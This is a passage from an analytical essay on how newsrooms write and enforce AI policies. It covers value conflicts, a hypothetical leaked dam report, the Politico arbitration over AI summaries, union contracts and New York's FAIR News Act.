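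European law leaves much of this decision to newsrooms. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The Act exempts text that has had human review or editorial control and for which someone holds editorial responsibility, according to the Reuters Institute. Most newsrooms that follow their own review rules probably qualify. Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television, who took part in the working groups on the EU's code of practice, doubts that the exemption will work well, because a reviewer can easily approve a text without opening its citations.

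### House style against fidelity to the source

The BBC uses a tool called Style Assist to rewrite regional stories in its house style. *Balancing Automation and Accuracy* (Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) reports that the tool cut rewriting time from 30 minutes to under five. A journalist reviews every story before publication.

A change of style can easily change the meaning. Suppose a witness told a reporter that he thought he might have seen a van. House styles tend to favour short, direct sentences, and a tool that follows one could turn this into "a witness saw a van". The new sentence fits the house style better but misreports what the witness said. A reviewer who reads only the new sentence will probably approve it, so the check has to compare it with the original.

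Quotation marks give sources some protection against misrepresentation. When Ars Technica retracted its article with fabricated quotations, it insisted that direct quotations "must always reflect what a source actually said". A paraphrase can misrepresent a source just as badly, but an equally exact rule for paraphrases is much harder to write. At Axios, a tool called Axiomizer suggests sharper sentences, and reporters decide whether to use them. The outlet does not yet trust the tool to check facts, because in tests it missed errors and flagged correct statements as wrong.

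The conflict also arises with audio. Producers at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation considered using AI to recreate the voice of Rolf Harris, a dead entertainer and convicted sex offender, reading his own letters. The words would have been genuine, but Harris never recorded them. Sashka Koloff, the broadcaster's standards editor, told CJR that the main question was whether the audience could be misled. The producers used real recordings instead.

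### Independence against reliance on technology companies

The Asahi is among the Japanese news organizations suing the US company Perplexity AI over copyright. "Journalism should not tolerate freeloading," its chair, Shiro Nakamura, said at a press conference (The Japan Times, 2025). In November 2026 the paper became the first Asian member of SPUR, a coalition that the BBC and four other organizations founded that February to set standards for how AI companies use journalism (Media Innovation, *朝日新聞社、AI企業とのコンテンツ利用ルール整備めざす国際連合「SPUR」にアジア初加盟*, 2026). The Asahi's own guidelines allow journalists to use AI services. A newspaper can consistently sue one AI company and buy from another, but it then depends on an industry it is also fighting and reporting on.

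Many outlets also sell to the AI industry. Axios' *Newsrooms grapple with rules for AI* (2023) observed that media organizations were issuing AI guidance while making deals to license their content for training. On December 2, 2026, AP (2026) announced a commercial agreement to supply its news to users of Apple's Siri AI, so an AP reporter who investigates Apple is investigating one of AP's customers.

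Newspapers have long had this problem with advertisers and dealt with it by keeping advertising staff away from editorial decisions. That separation works less well when the company also makes the tool the reporter uses to search documents. Ole Reissmann, Der Spiegel's director of AI, described the unease to the Reuters Institute, saying that his magazine hands its journalism to "an AI system we don't control", which reassembles it under the magazine's name.

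Careful purchasing can reduce the dependence. Factchequeado, which checks facts for Spanish speakers in the United States, commissioned its chatbot from a Spanish supplier, partly because European data protection rules would apply. It also got the supplier to agree to run regular automated tests, and it runs its own tests every two weeks.

### Four ways to settle a conflict

When values conflict, a policy can ban a practice outright, set a threshold above which a duty applies, refer the decision to a named editor, or not mention the conflict.

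Bans make the most sense when the harm is serious and hard to undo. Anyone can apply the Stanford Daily's rule on confidential documents in seconds, and everyone who joins the paper has to sign the policy. But a ban also blocks harmless uses, such as running a model on a laptop with no internet connection.

Thresholds allow harmless uses of AI, but they only help if staff can tell which uses cross them. The Asahi sorts AI use into three kinds. "Support" covers research, transcription and proofreading help. "Organizing" means condensing existing information for an article, and "generating" means AI creates text, data or structure. The paper explains its use of AI to readers when generation plays a large part. A reporter can apply these categories more easily than a word like "meaningful", although staff could still disagree about what counts as "a large part".

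The Guardian and the BBC both rely on referral to an editor, which works better for cases that nobody foresaw. Reuters has a committee, chaired by its editor-in-chief, that examines AI tools each month and can shut one down. A monthly committee is suited to choosing tools, but it can't help a reporter who needs an answer the same evening. An editor can, but two editors may decide the same case differently unless they record their reasons.

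If the policy does not mention a conflict, whoever is on shift decides, which can work. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told the Reuters Institute that thousands of BBC staff make editorial decisions with significant risks every day, mostly by themselves and mostly well. But those staff draw on years of shared practice, and few newsrooms have much experience with decisions such as whether to upload a leaked document to a chatbot.

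Of these conflicts, policies most often omit the one over independence, and they rarely cover procurement. They also give house style little attention, since their rules on fidelity mostly concern quotations, not paraphrases that a tool has tightened.

Many policies include both speed and accuracy, usually without ranking them. The AP's 2023 values, which Barrett listed in *Standards around generative AI*, are one example, though White noted in October 2026 in *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* that the agency has since updated its standards. Yamazaki, in *Nikkei's view on AI in journalism*, stresses reporting "accurately and quickly". The Washington Times promises faster breaking news "while maintaining" its journalistic standards, which suggests that the two never conflict.

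Few policies explicitly rank their values. Reuters' rule on verification comes close to ranking accuracy above speed, because an unchecked alert must wait, however valuable it would be to traders. A policy could make that ranking explicit by saying that a story waits if nobody can check the AI's output in time. An arbitrator had to weigh speed against accuracy in a dispute at the US outlet Politico, which suggests that newsrooms cannot always leave the ranking undecided.

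### A leaked document on deadline

An invented case shows how much the rules decide when several values conflict. An employee of a foreign dam operator gives a reporter a 400-page internal report in a language the reporter does not read. Only a dozen people had access to the report. A rival outlet also has a copy, and the editor wants a story in four hours. A fluent reader who took two minutes a page would need more than 13 hours to read it. A commercial language model could translate and summarize it within minutes.

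Suppose the model's summary states that engineers found cracks in the dam in March, but the original says only that they could not rule out cracks. The reporter has to decide whether to upload the report, how much to trust the summary, and what to tell readers.

In a March 2025 interview with the European Broadcasting Union, the BBC said its internal guidance was against using generative AI directly to create news content, though it saw value in summaries and reformatting (EBU, 2025). A journalist would have to review any AI-assisted article, and a senior editorial figure would be accountable for it.

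The BBC's summary tool, At a Glance, condenses articles that the BBC already has, so it is a poor precedent for summarizing a leak that nobody in the newsroom has read. None of these rules settles whether the report may go to an outside company, or whether someone who knows the language must check the sentence about cracks, so the senior editor would have to decide both. Readers would probably see a notice, because the written rule covers "any use". Even under the BBC's narrower practice, an editor might conclude that readers would feel misled if they later learned that nobody had read the original.

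The Asahi Shimbun's guidelines partly settle the question about the upload, since the reporter should choose a service that does not train on the report. According to Media Innovation, they also still require journalists to check facts and seek corroboration, and they leave judgement and responsibility with people. The reporter therefore could not print the claim about cracks based only on the model's output.

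The paper still has to judge whether to send a report this sensitive to any outside service. The notice to readers depends on how the reporter uses the output. If the summary only helps the reporter find the important pages, it seems to count as "support", and readers would not be told about it. If translated passages appear in the article, the paper has to decide whether the model organized existing information or generated text, and only a large amount of generation requires an explanation. Translation doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the model writes new words to convey existing content.

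**Ars Technica** bans using AI to generate, extract or summarize attributed material. The ban would cover any sentence beginning "The operator's report says", so the reporter could not take such a sentence from the AI summary. The reporter would need someone who knows the language to read at least the passages used in the story. That person would see that the engineers had not found cracks, but the story might miss the deadline.

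The rule is less clear about using the model only to find relevant pages for a human translator. That might count as extraction, although the translator would supply everything the article attributes. The attribution rule does not cover the upload or require a notice to readers. It does limit what the site can tell readers about its own work, because a reporter who has seen only a machine summary may not describe the report as "reviewed".

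Business Insider told staff in September 2025 that they could use AI to draft stories, possibly without telling readers, according to UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*, which cites the newsletter Status. If a model may draft a story, it can presumably also translate and summarize the evidence for it. The permission does not settle how carefully reporters must check the output, or whether they may put a confidential report into the tool.

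An earlier memo from the then editor-in-chief, which Talking Biz News published, did address the choice of supplier. It approved only ChatGPT and told staff to avoid services with "restrictive and opaque terms". That would be a sensible test for the leak, but the memo dates from the first months of newsroom experiments with ChatGPT and may no longer apply, and readers might not be told anything.

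The four outlets differ most over what the reporter may publish, and only the Asahi's rules deal directly with the upload. Yet the upload is the one step nobody can reverse. The newsroom can correct a false sentence about cracks, but it cannot be sure of retrieving a report from another company's servers. If the dam operator learned which service held a copy, it could try to obtain the account records through a court. A notice that named the service would show the operator where to look, so disclosure also conflicts with confidentiality here. Disclosing the use of AI for translation without naming the product would avoid most of that risk.

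A policy could settle much of the case in advance. It could require staff to translate leaked documents with a program that runs on the newsroom's own computers, allow an outside service only with a named editor's permission, and require someone who reads the language to check every passage the story relies on. That check would take far less than 13 hours, since a story of this kind might rest on ten pages.

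### Why outlets weigh the same values differently

Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi trace such differences to funding and mission. They compared public documents from Reuters, the BBC and the Guardian, including policies, trial reports and industry presentations published through 2025. All three keep journalists responsible for accuracy, but they give AI very different amounts of work.

Reuters sells fast news to clients, and its use of AI reflects that. Jalalian Ebrahimi reports that automation increased its coverage of company earnings by 400%. The publicly funded BBC depends on its reputation for impartiality. It limits its main AI tools to tasks such as summarizing and restyling, and a journalist must approve each story. The Guardian has belonged to a trust since 1936 and relies heavily on contributions from readers. At the time of the research, it prohibited publishing text or images produced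 by generative AI except in specific circumstances.

The explanation is plausible, but three cases cannot establish it, because these organizations also differ in size, product and audience. Ars Technica and Business Insider have nearly opposite rules on AI text, although both are commercial sites. The Guardian changed its guidance in March 2026 while its ownership stayed the same, and now permits limited uses such as image descriptions, transcription and the analysis of parliamentary documents. Jalalian Ebrahimi's conclusion that successful adoption depends on a fit between technology and institutional identity needs even more evidence. Policies and presentations show what an organization intends, but testing success would require comparable error rates from all three organizations.

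The researchers' idea of a "verification tax", the time staff spend checking AI output, helps explain the conflict between speed and accuracy. Style Assist saves the BBC at least 25 minutes a story, so an extra check that took as long would cancel the gain. Every newsroom that adopts such a tool therefore has a reason to keep the check short, however it is funded.

Pressure can also come from inside the newsroom. In December 2024, nearly 500 Guardian journalists went on strike over the planned sale of the Observer, its sister paper. The National Union of Journalists accused management of using AI to suggest headlines and write image descriptions during the strike, though management disputes the details. A rule that requires a senior editor's permission offers staff little protection in such a dispute, because the editors who can approve AI use may be the ones trying to publish without them.

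## The view that people, not machines, should carry the values

Many editors think more detailed rules will not do much to fix vague or conflicting ones. They think that AI is a tool, that a newsroom's existing standards already apply to everything the newsroom publishes, and that only a person can answer for the result, so they believe a newsroom mainly needs journalists who understand both the standards and the tool. James Fletcher of the BBC holds a similar view, as do several editors CJR interviewed in July 2026. Nearly all of them also keep written rules, but they expect less of those rules than people who want stricter ones.

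### Why only a person can be responsible

An invented quotation misleads readers just as badly whether a chatbot or a reporter made it up, so a standard for published articles doesn't need to mention the tool. IPSO takes this position, and Steigenberger adds that "responsibility for published content always rests with the publisher".

Others place the responsibility on individual journalists. LatAm Journalism Review's *How legacy news organizations in Latin America are building AI policies* quotes Lorena Obregón, who coordinates the Media Lab at the Peruvian newspaper El Comercio, explaining the paper's guide. She says that AI "won't bear legal or ethical responsibility" and that journalists must answer for every word, fact and image. Laura Zelenko of Bloomberg News told CJR that "every journalist is responsible for every word they publish". A columnist in the Kansas Press Association's *Our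 pledge to the people of Kansas* (2026) writes, "If we get something wrong, it's our own fault."

In a newsroom, being responsible means explaining how an error happened, correcting it and perhaps losing a job over it. A model can write an apology, but it has no job or reputation to lose, so if a newsroom blamed the model, nobody would face the consequences. A reporter who expects to answer for a quotation has a good reason to check it. Lewis, Zamith and Dodds point out in *Journalism in the Age of AI* that journalists also can't question a model about its reasoning as they would a human source.

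This argument shows that some person must be responsible, but not which one. In November 2025, reporters at Suncoast Searchlight, a non-profit newsroom in Florida, wrote to their board about their editor-in-chief's undisclosed use of AI editing tools. According to Lewis and colleagues, the AI had sometimes inserted invented quotations into the reporters' drafts. A rule that reporters answer for every word under their byline would have made them responsible for quotations they had never seen. Also in November 2025, the Colombian newspaper El Espectador apologized to readers after an intern had used AI for months to fabricate quotations and sources. The newspaper itself accepted responsibility for letting the articles through its checks.

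Holding journalists responsible for AI errors is fair only if they knew that AI was involved and had the means to check its work. Personal responsibility therefore also places duties on the employer.

### Why judgement might work better than rules

The second part of the argument is that news judgement depends on context. When producers at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation wanted to recreate Rolf Harris's voice, a ban on invented quotations would not have applied, because Harris had written the words himself in letters. A rule requiring a label would have let the programme go ahead. Sashka Koloff told CJR that, besides the risk of misleading the audience, staff considered how comfortable they were with the idea, how they could do it ethically and how they would tell viewers. They could have asked the same questions about an actor reading the letters.

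Rules also go out of date. The Wall Street Journal aims to review its guidelines every six months, or after a big change in the technology. It is now drafting rules for "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and AI writes the code. The Journal could hardly have planned for that when it first drafted its guidelines in 2023. Zetland prefers principles for this reason, but Tav Klitgaard told CJR that the company has already had to revisit its principles and will probably do so again soon. So the speed of change is at least as good a reason to revise rules often as to avoid writing them.

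The last step in the argument is that trained staff can apply a broad principle to a case nobody foresaw. As evidence, Fletcher points to BBC staff who already make risky editorial decisions on their own and can turn to a central team for help. The Editorial Policy unit is responsible for the BBC's editorial principles, and Fletcher's team works to ensure that AI does not undermine them. He told the Reuters Institute that it does this "through culture as much as through compliance". No central office could approve thousands of decisions a day, so an organization of that size has to trust its staff to some extent, whatever its rules are.

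The BBC supports that trust with training, according to Laura Ellis, its head of technology forecasting. In an interview with Ashton in *How the BBC is using artificial intelligence*, she says that written guidelines need training alongside them, and that staff must be able to ask how a tool works and whether the BBC has made the right decision about it. The BBC runs sessions for this in what it calls the Blue Room.

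But Fletcher was describing a model that the BBC wants to extend to AI, and he gave no figures for how often staff make the right decisions. The comparison is also imperfect, because a producer deciding whether to name a suspect knows the decision is risky, while one who pastes in a machine-translated paragraph may not realize they are making a decision. Ellis also says the BBC has long had editorial guidelines that everyone must follow, so written rules probably did a good deal to shape its culture.

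### Controlled change in Dutch newsrooms

*On Controlled Change* (Dodds, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes journalists in the Netherlands working out their own terms for using AI. Between May and August 2023, the researchers interviewed 13 journalists, editors and managers from organisations including the public broadcaster NOS, the news agency ANP and the newspaper de Volkskrant. The study was published in the peer-reviewed journal *Journalism Studies* in 2026. Its title echoes an editor-in-chief who expected "a controlled change" and no enormous upheaval. The researchers use the phrase to mean that journalists decide how AI enters their work, rather than rejecting it or passively accepting it.

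The interviewees did this by writing guidelines, which one editor called "a living document", inviting data scientists onto the news floor to help, and experimenting with the tools. One newsroom sent its IT department a wish list and held an evening session on writing prompts together. A journalist elsewhere asked ChatGPT for story ideas about a year of war in Ukraine and received ten, only some of them useful.

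The third way was to assess what AI should not do. A technology journalist objected to having a model summarize a 30-page report: "You leave the thinking, which is the journalists' work, to a model." An editor-in-chief ranked accuracy above speed more clearly than most written policies do: "We want to be right, we want to be careful. Fast is second."

The study shows that these journalists took control seriously. It does not show that they had control, because the researchers did not observe anyone at work or count errors. The interviews lasted 34 minutes on average and took place within a year of ChatGPT's release.

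A second set of Dutch interviews, 14 at four outlets, is less reassuring (Dodds, 2024). Three of the outlets (de Volkskrant, NOS and the broadcaster RTL) also appear in the other study. A technology journalist at de Volkskrant saw no solid conversation about AI and no guidelines. An editor at RTL admitted to working out in a management office what staff should do about AI, while the journalists already understood the tools better from using them. One journalist thought most editors "have no idea what AI is".

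### Whether AI may write

People who agree that a journalist must be responsible for the result still disagree about how much of the work AI may do. Some let AI assist but not write. Bloomberg tells its journalists not to use AI to write or edit a story from scratch, and Axios does not use it to create text. Seven Days (2026), a Vermont media company, prohibits some uses of AI text and promises that "humans will always be in the driver's seat".

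Other policies are more permissive. Business Insider, for example, lets AI draft text if a journalist takes responsibility for it. Poynter's template keeps journalists "responsible for everything we produce and publish", including chatbot answers that no one has read in advance. Listín Diario, a newspaper in the Dominican Republic, falls in between. It forbids articles created entirely with AI and does not let AI tools make decisions.

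All these outlets hold people responsible, so a newsroom can't decide what to permit from that principle alone. They disagree about whether writing is part of the judgement a journalist contributes. The best argument for narrow permission is that reporters often discover while drafting that two accounts conflict or that a claim has no source, and someone who starts from a finished AI draft may never notice.

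Supporters of wide permission can answer that editors have always been responsible for text they did not write. But an editor who doubts a quotation can ask the reporter who said it and when, while a model has no memory of an interview to consult. Wide permission is therefore most reasonable when the journalist did the reporting and can compare each line of the draft with the notes, and much riskier when the model also gathered or summarized the evidence.

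By that reasoning, a ban on AI writing can miss the greater risk. The policy the Kansas columnist quotes bans stories written by AI but allows AI, case by case, to review large documents and videos of long meetings. The columnist says reporters should watch the sections of a meeting that the tool flags, but anything important the tool missed will be in the sections it did not flag. A reporter could more thoroughly check a draft that AI wrote from their own notes. Ars Technica's rule addresses more of this risk because it also covers extracting and summarizing material for attribution.

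### Dodds's case against uniform rules

Tomás Dodds, who worked on both Dutch studies and now teaches at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, criticizes the way many newsrooms set their rules. *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?* (Shreiner, 2026) reports the concern that local newsrooms with few resources will imitate larger papers with very different audiences and business models. "Newsrooms are different, they have different needs, and they serve different audiences," Dodds says. He also finds the usual promise to keep a human in the loop too vague.

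The Dutch interviews suggest another problem with top-down rules, since the managers who write them may know the tools less well than the journalists who have to follow them. Dodds starts with the staff instead. His Public Tech Media Lab arranges discussions in which colleagues share how they use AI and then develop a policy from what they learn, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *UW research examines AI's role in journalism*. At Isthmus, a local news outlet in Madison, he led two sessions on how staff did and did not want to use AI, then drafted a policy for them to review. The lab says the policy is now in place.

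Listín Diario also began with its staff. It learned from an anonymous survey that many were already using AI, which one editor told LatAm Journalism Review had been "like an open secret in the newsroom". The paper drew on policies from the New York Times, the Financial Times and the Washington Post too, so a newsroom can borrow from larger outlets and still consult its staff.

Dodds's criticism applies to some rules more than others. A small newspaper may need its own rules on disclosure or choosing suppliers, because its readers and budget are different. But readers in Madison and New York have the same interest in real quotations, so a small newspaper loses nothing by copying a good rule for checking them.

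### The reporter who most needs guidance

An obvious objection to relying on judgement is that it gives the least help to new reporters, who need it most and may not know what good judgement about AI involves. An experienced editor can do a lot more with a broad principle.

The Wisconsin State Journal fired the reporter Audrey Korte over what it called unauthorized use of AI. The paper's owner, Lee Enterprises, had installed Microsoft's Copilot on her computer, but she says the paper gave her no training and no written AI policy. Dodds told Shreiner it was fair to say that journalists should know some basic things, but that Korte was working for an organization with no clear guidelines, structures or training. If that is right, the paper held Korte responsible for her use of AI without first giving her the guidance she needed to use it well.

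A May 2026 report co-produced by the Buenos Aires press union found that seven in ten Argentine journalists who use AI at work believe their employer lacks clear policies on it. Ninety percent of the press workers surveyed said their organization had a gap in AI training.

The usual reply is that training and referral provide the guidance a broad principle lacks. Everyone at Reuters takes an updated AI course each year, and the agency holds monthly town halls and regular demonstrations. Tess Jeffers told CJR that the Wall Street Journal uses its introductory sessions to explain the reasons behind its rules, but that sessions where colleagues show how they use AI work even better. El Cronista, a business newspaper in Buenos Aires, has no formal AI manual. Its team leaders apply directives from management, and outside consultants have helped train the staff.

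Knowing the reason for a rule helps reporters when the rule does not mention the tool they are using. Many newsrooms treat transcription as a minor use of AI, but Dodds considers it "huge" because of the risk to confidentiality. A reporter who understands that risk will probably hesitate to use a new transcription app, even if no policy mentions it.

Referral helps less often, because a reporter has to notice a problem before asking about it, and an invented quotation can look ordinary. The reporter also has to be willing to admit using AI, and many at Listín Diario were not. Someone with enough knowledge and time then has to answer. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible AI lead at YLE, told the Reuters Institute that the middle managers she had to ask to take on AI governance were already "super packed".

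Training and referral are therefore a good answer for the BBC and Reuters, but a weaker one for a local paper where the editor on duty is the only person to ask. Even the large organizations do not rely on them alone. The Journal has written guidelines, and Reuters has its monthly committee. At Listín Diario, editor Yadimir Crespo says staff feel more confident with a manual to consult.

Klitgaard doubts that anyone at Zetland ever looks at its policy, because the company's ethics are so ingrained. That may be true of people who have worked there for years, but an intern in their first week has not had time to absorb those ethics. An instruction to check every quotation against the recording takes almost no time to write, and the intern can follow it on the first day.

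## The view that policies need binding force

Telling an intern to check every quotation protects readers only as long as the intern's editors follow the rule too. Journalists' unions, some researchers and some legislators doubt that editors always will when checking takes time or costs money. They want AI rules that management cannot waive, and they want someone outside the newsroom, such as an arbitrator or a court, to decide whether a rule was broken and what should follow.

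### Whom a policy binds

In the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), Jon Schleuss, president of the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA, says that newsrooms can change their guidelines "at will" and that the guidelines are "not enforceable."

A policy could pass all five tests of a specification and still lack binding force. Suppose it requires an editor to approve every AI summary, and the publisher then launches a summary feature with no editor. Everyone can see the breach, but if the publisher also decides what counts as a breach and what the penalty is, it can choose to do nothing. The policy then records only what management intended when it wrote the text.

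Vague wording makes policies harder to enforce. If management alone decides what an undefined word such as "appropriate" means, it can approve any use without breaking the rule. CNTI found in its February 2026 briefing that few policies turn their priorities into concrete steps or include clear oversight mechanisms. Claudia Báez writes in the same briefing that policies in Latin America rarely become part of the daily workflow, so human review survives "as a concept rather than as a practical safety measure".

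Newsroom rules bind reporters because an employer can discipline or fire them, as the Wisconsin State Journal did with Audrey Korte. Reporters have no such power over a publisher. CNTI notes a similar imbalance in older social media policies, which often protected the news organization, sometimes at the expense of individual journalists. The argument for binding force is therefore mostly about managers' decisions, such as buying a tool or launching a product.

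### Politico's contract and its two AI products

One of the first major tests of the argument came at Politico, a US political news outlet owned by the German publisher Axel Springer. Its journalists and those of its sister publication E&E News ratified their first union contract in 2024. According to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract required Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. It also required any AI used in newsgathering to comply with Politico's own ethical standards and include human oversight.

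The dispute concerned two products. Live Summaries put AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and that year's vice-presidential debate on Politico's homepage. Politico developed the second product, Report-Builder, with the company Capitol AI and launched it in March 2025. It generated 500-word policy reports for subscribers to the paid service Politico Pro. Each report had a headline and cited articles by Politico's journalists.

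The hearing opened in July 2025. *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI* (Roush, 2025) lists the union's allegations. According to the union, one live summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's Stylebook bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people. Politico then removed the errors quietly instead of following its usual corrections procedure. The union also alleged that Report-Builder had described Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as still law and had made up lobbying causes for nonexistent groups.

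Politico's main defence was that the journalists' contract did not cover tools from its technology and business side, according to Boston DSA's *AI in Court*, an account by a socialist group that sympathizes with the union. Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, testified that Report-Builder was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its output. Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, relays this testimony from Nieman Lab's report on the hearing transcript. Asked whether he would run some of the faulty reports on Politico's site, Schatz said no, because they did not reflect reality. MediaPost also quotes him as saying, "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article."

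This defence has some merit, because publishers sell many things that newsroom standards have never covered, such as conference tickets and advertising space. But Report-Builder's output carried Politico's brand, drew on its reporters' bylined work and went to people who pay for reliable information about policy. The argument about review is also circular, because Politico cited the lack of editorial review as a reason that a clause requiring human oversight did not apply.

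The arbitrator ruled for the union on November 26, 2025. According to the union, he found that Politico had posted Live Summaries in the most prominent part of the homepage without human editing and outside its normal publishing system, and had left factual errors, missing context and Stylebook breaches uncorrected. The union says he also found that Report-Builder's reports had received no editorial review and contained "glaring errors" and misinterpretations that would not have met newsroom standards. Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* adds that the arbitrator called some of the material "erroneous and even absurd". Politico had not given the union notice or a chance to bargain in either case.

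He also wrote that AI was "the clear winner" if speed was the goal, but that AI as Politico had used it could not yet match human work if accuracy and accountability were the baseline.

Most of what the public knows about the ruling comes from passages the union chose to release. The trade press also relied on the union, and Ponsford (2025), in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*, attributes the findings to it. But the same article prints a full statement in which Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief say they respect the decision, without disputing any finding. Schatz, a witness for management, also gave testimony that supports the finding on errors. The main facts are therefore fairly secure, but the arbitrator's reasoning is much harder to assess.

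The ruling did not itself close the products, and the two sides negotiated over a remedy for about six months. In May, the NewsGuild's *VICTORY* (2026) announced that Politico had agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries.

### What the arbitrator had to interpret

The case matters to anyone who writes newsroom rules because an outsider had to apply words that policies normally leave to editors, such as "newsgathering". In its narrow sense, the word means finding things out by interviewing people or reading documents, so software that rewrites a newsroom's published articles gathers no news. The arbitrator found that both products lacked the human oversight the contract required, so he must have read the clause more broadly. The union's summaries don't include his definition, so another newsroom with the same clause still can't tell exactly what it covers. The contract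 could have avoided the argument by covering any AI text that Politico publishes or sells under its own name.

The arbitrator could apply "human oversight" more easily here than he usually would. Many policies don't specify how carefully a reviewer must read, but he found no review at all, so he did not have to decide how much would have been enough. MediaPost's account is slightly different. It describes a Politico tool called LETO as subject to editorial control but so fast that editors could barely keep up with its summaries. If LETO was the system behind Live Summaries, the ruling suggests that nominal editorial control does not count as oversight when editors cannot edit the feed in time.

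The arbitrator had a more exact guide to "ethical standards" in Politico's stylebook. It bars the phrase "criminal migrants", which settles a question that the two sides would have had to argue about under a general promise of fairness. Politico presumably wrote that entry for human reporters, without AI in mind, yet it worked as a specification for a machine's output. An outlet whose standards consist mostly of words such as "appropriate" would give an arbitrator much less guidance.

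The Stylebook could not settle every question. A summary can follow every entry and still be false, and the arbitrator also found that the summaries lacked context. Experienced editors often disagree about how much context a story needs. The errors here were bad enough that he probably did not need fine editorial judgement, but in a closer case an outsider would be second-guessing editors on questions they regard as their own.

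### Union contracts and press councils

By July 2026, two years of union negotiations had produced the strongest AI safeguards in newsrooms, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes the researchers Ananny and Karr, who find that media workers want contractual limits on the use of their names, likenesses and work, and the right to keep that work out of AI training.

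Limits like these mainly protect workers, and readers benefit only indirectly. Even at Politico, the duty to give notice depends on a tool's effect on staff. A summarizing tool that regularly dropped one party's arguments but didn't change anyone's duties might not trigger it. Amos Laor, a lawyer for the union, responds that ethical standards are a labour right, because journalists' reputations and their relationship with readers depend on them. That is a good reason for a union to defend accuracy. But a misled subscriber cannot file a grievance, so the union decides whether to bring a case, and it has to weigh accuracy against everything else its members want.

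Most US journalists cannot file one either. A Pew Research Center survey cited by the Columbia Journalism Review found that only about one in six belonged to a union in 2022, although another 41% said they would join one if they could. The NewsGuild has tried to reach further with a campaign called News Not Slop. Its published demands, which Ponsford quotes, include that outlets use AI for "assistance, not for original work creation" and that journalists have the final say over published work, but a publisher with no union contract can ignore them.

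Press councils, which hear complaints against news outlets under a shared code and usually have the industry's support, fill some of this gap. In Britain, publishers that join IPSO sign a contract with it, and the regulator can require them to publish a correction or its ruling. A reader who complained to such a body about a false AI summary would only need to show that the outlet had published something inaccurate, not that the tool was used in "newsgathering" or changed anyone's job. A publisher might still argue that a report sold to subscribers is not editorial content.

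But a press council generally acts after publication, on material that someone has noticed. It can't easily deal with a reporter who uploads a confidential document, because no reader sees the upload. Membership is also voluntary in many countries.

None of these arrangements binds the companies that supply the AI. Piasecki and Helberger (2025), whose research CNTI summarizes, examined the terms of service of 16 AI tools and interviewed people who make decisions about them in newsrooms. Most of the contracts allowed the developer to change the terms without notice. A newsroom could promise its staff in a union contract that an approved tool will not store their recordings, and the supplier could then change its terms and make that promise impossible to keep. Large publishers may be able to negotiate better terms, but CNTI says the imbalance of power between news organizations and AI developers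 makes it hard to manage the risk by contract.

### New York's FAIR News Act

A law can reach newsrooms that have no union and belong to no press council. Senator Patricia Fahy introduced a bill for such a law in New York in July 2025, and its first version was much like a union contract. The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would have required employers to tell staff when and how they used generative AI to create content. A worker would have had to review any material that AI created wholly or "in material part", with the authority to approve, reject or change it. The bill also prohibited layoffs or cuts in hours caused by AI, required consent before employers used journalists' work to train AI, and ordered safeguards for confidential sources.

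Legislators removed all of these provisions and kept only a duty to label. The New York State Senate's amended text covers news content that was "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI and is accessible in the state. It requires a conspicuous notice at the top of the page, image or video, or a spoken one at the start of audio. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction without proving that anyone was harmed, and the court could impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The bill passed the Senate 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026).

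The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* welcomes the removal of the bill's "onerous provisions" but still opposes the narrower version. The president of the NewsGuild of New York (2026) calls the bill "an important first step".

As a specification, the bill is exact about the notice and where it goes, but much weaker on what triggers the duty, because it never defines "substantially". Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, asked the Ethics and Journalism Initiative whether using AI to polish grammar would be acceptable while using it for research would not. The bill is also unclear about who must act. Its main sentence says that the *content* "shall conspicuously imprint" the notice, which leaves open whether an agency or a website that republishes its story would be responsible for a missing label.

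The exemption from labeling is also hard to apply. It covers content eligible for copyright registration, which in the United States depends on human authorship. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) points out that, under federal guidance, whether a work containing AI material has enough human authorship is decided case by case. An editor on deadline would therefore have to settle a question of copyright law for each story. The EU's AI Act instead bases its exemption on human review and editorial responsibility, which an editor can at least arrange in advance.

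Politico's failure was publishing Live Summaries unedited, and the amended bill would have let it continue as long as it put a clear notice above them. The review clause in Fahy's first version addressed that failure directly, but it was among the parts that legislators dropped.

Press freedom groups object to the bill for a different reason. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argues that a compulsory label makes a news outlet carry the government's preferred message. He also worries that an injunction could stop publication, and critics more generally fear that states hostile to the press would copy the law. R Street cites *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the 1974 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against government intrusion into the editorial process and struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. A label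 is much shorter than a candidate's reply, but the state would still be telling a newspaper what to print.

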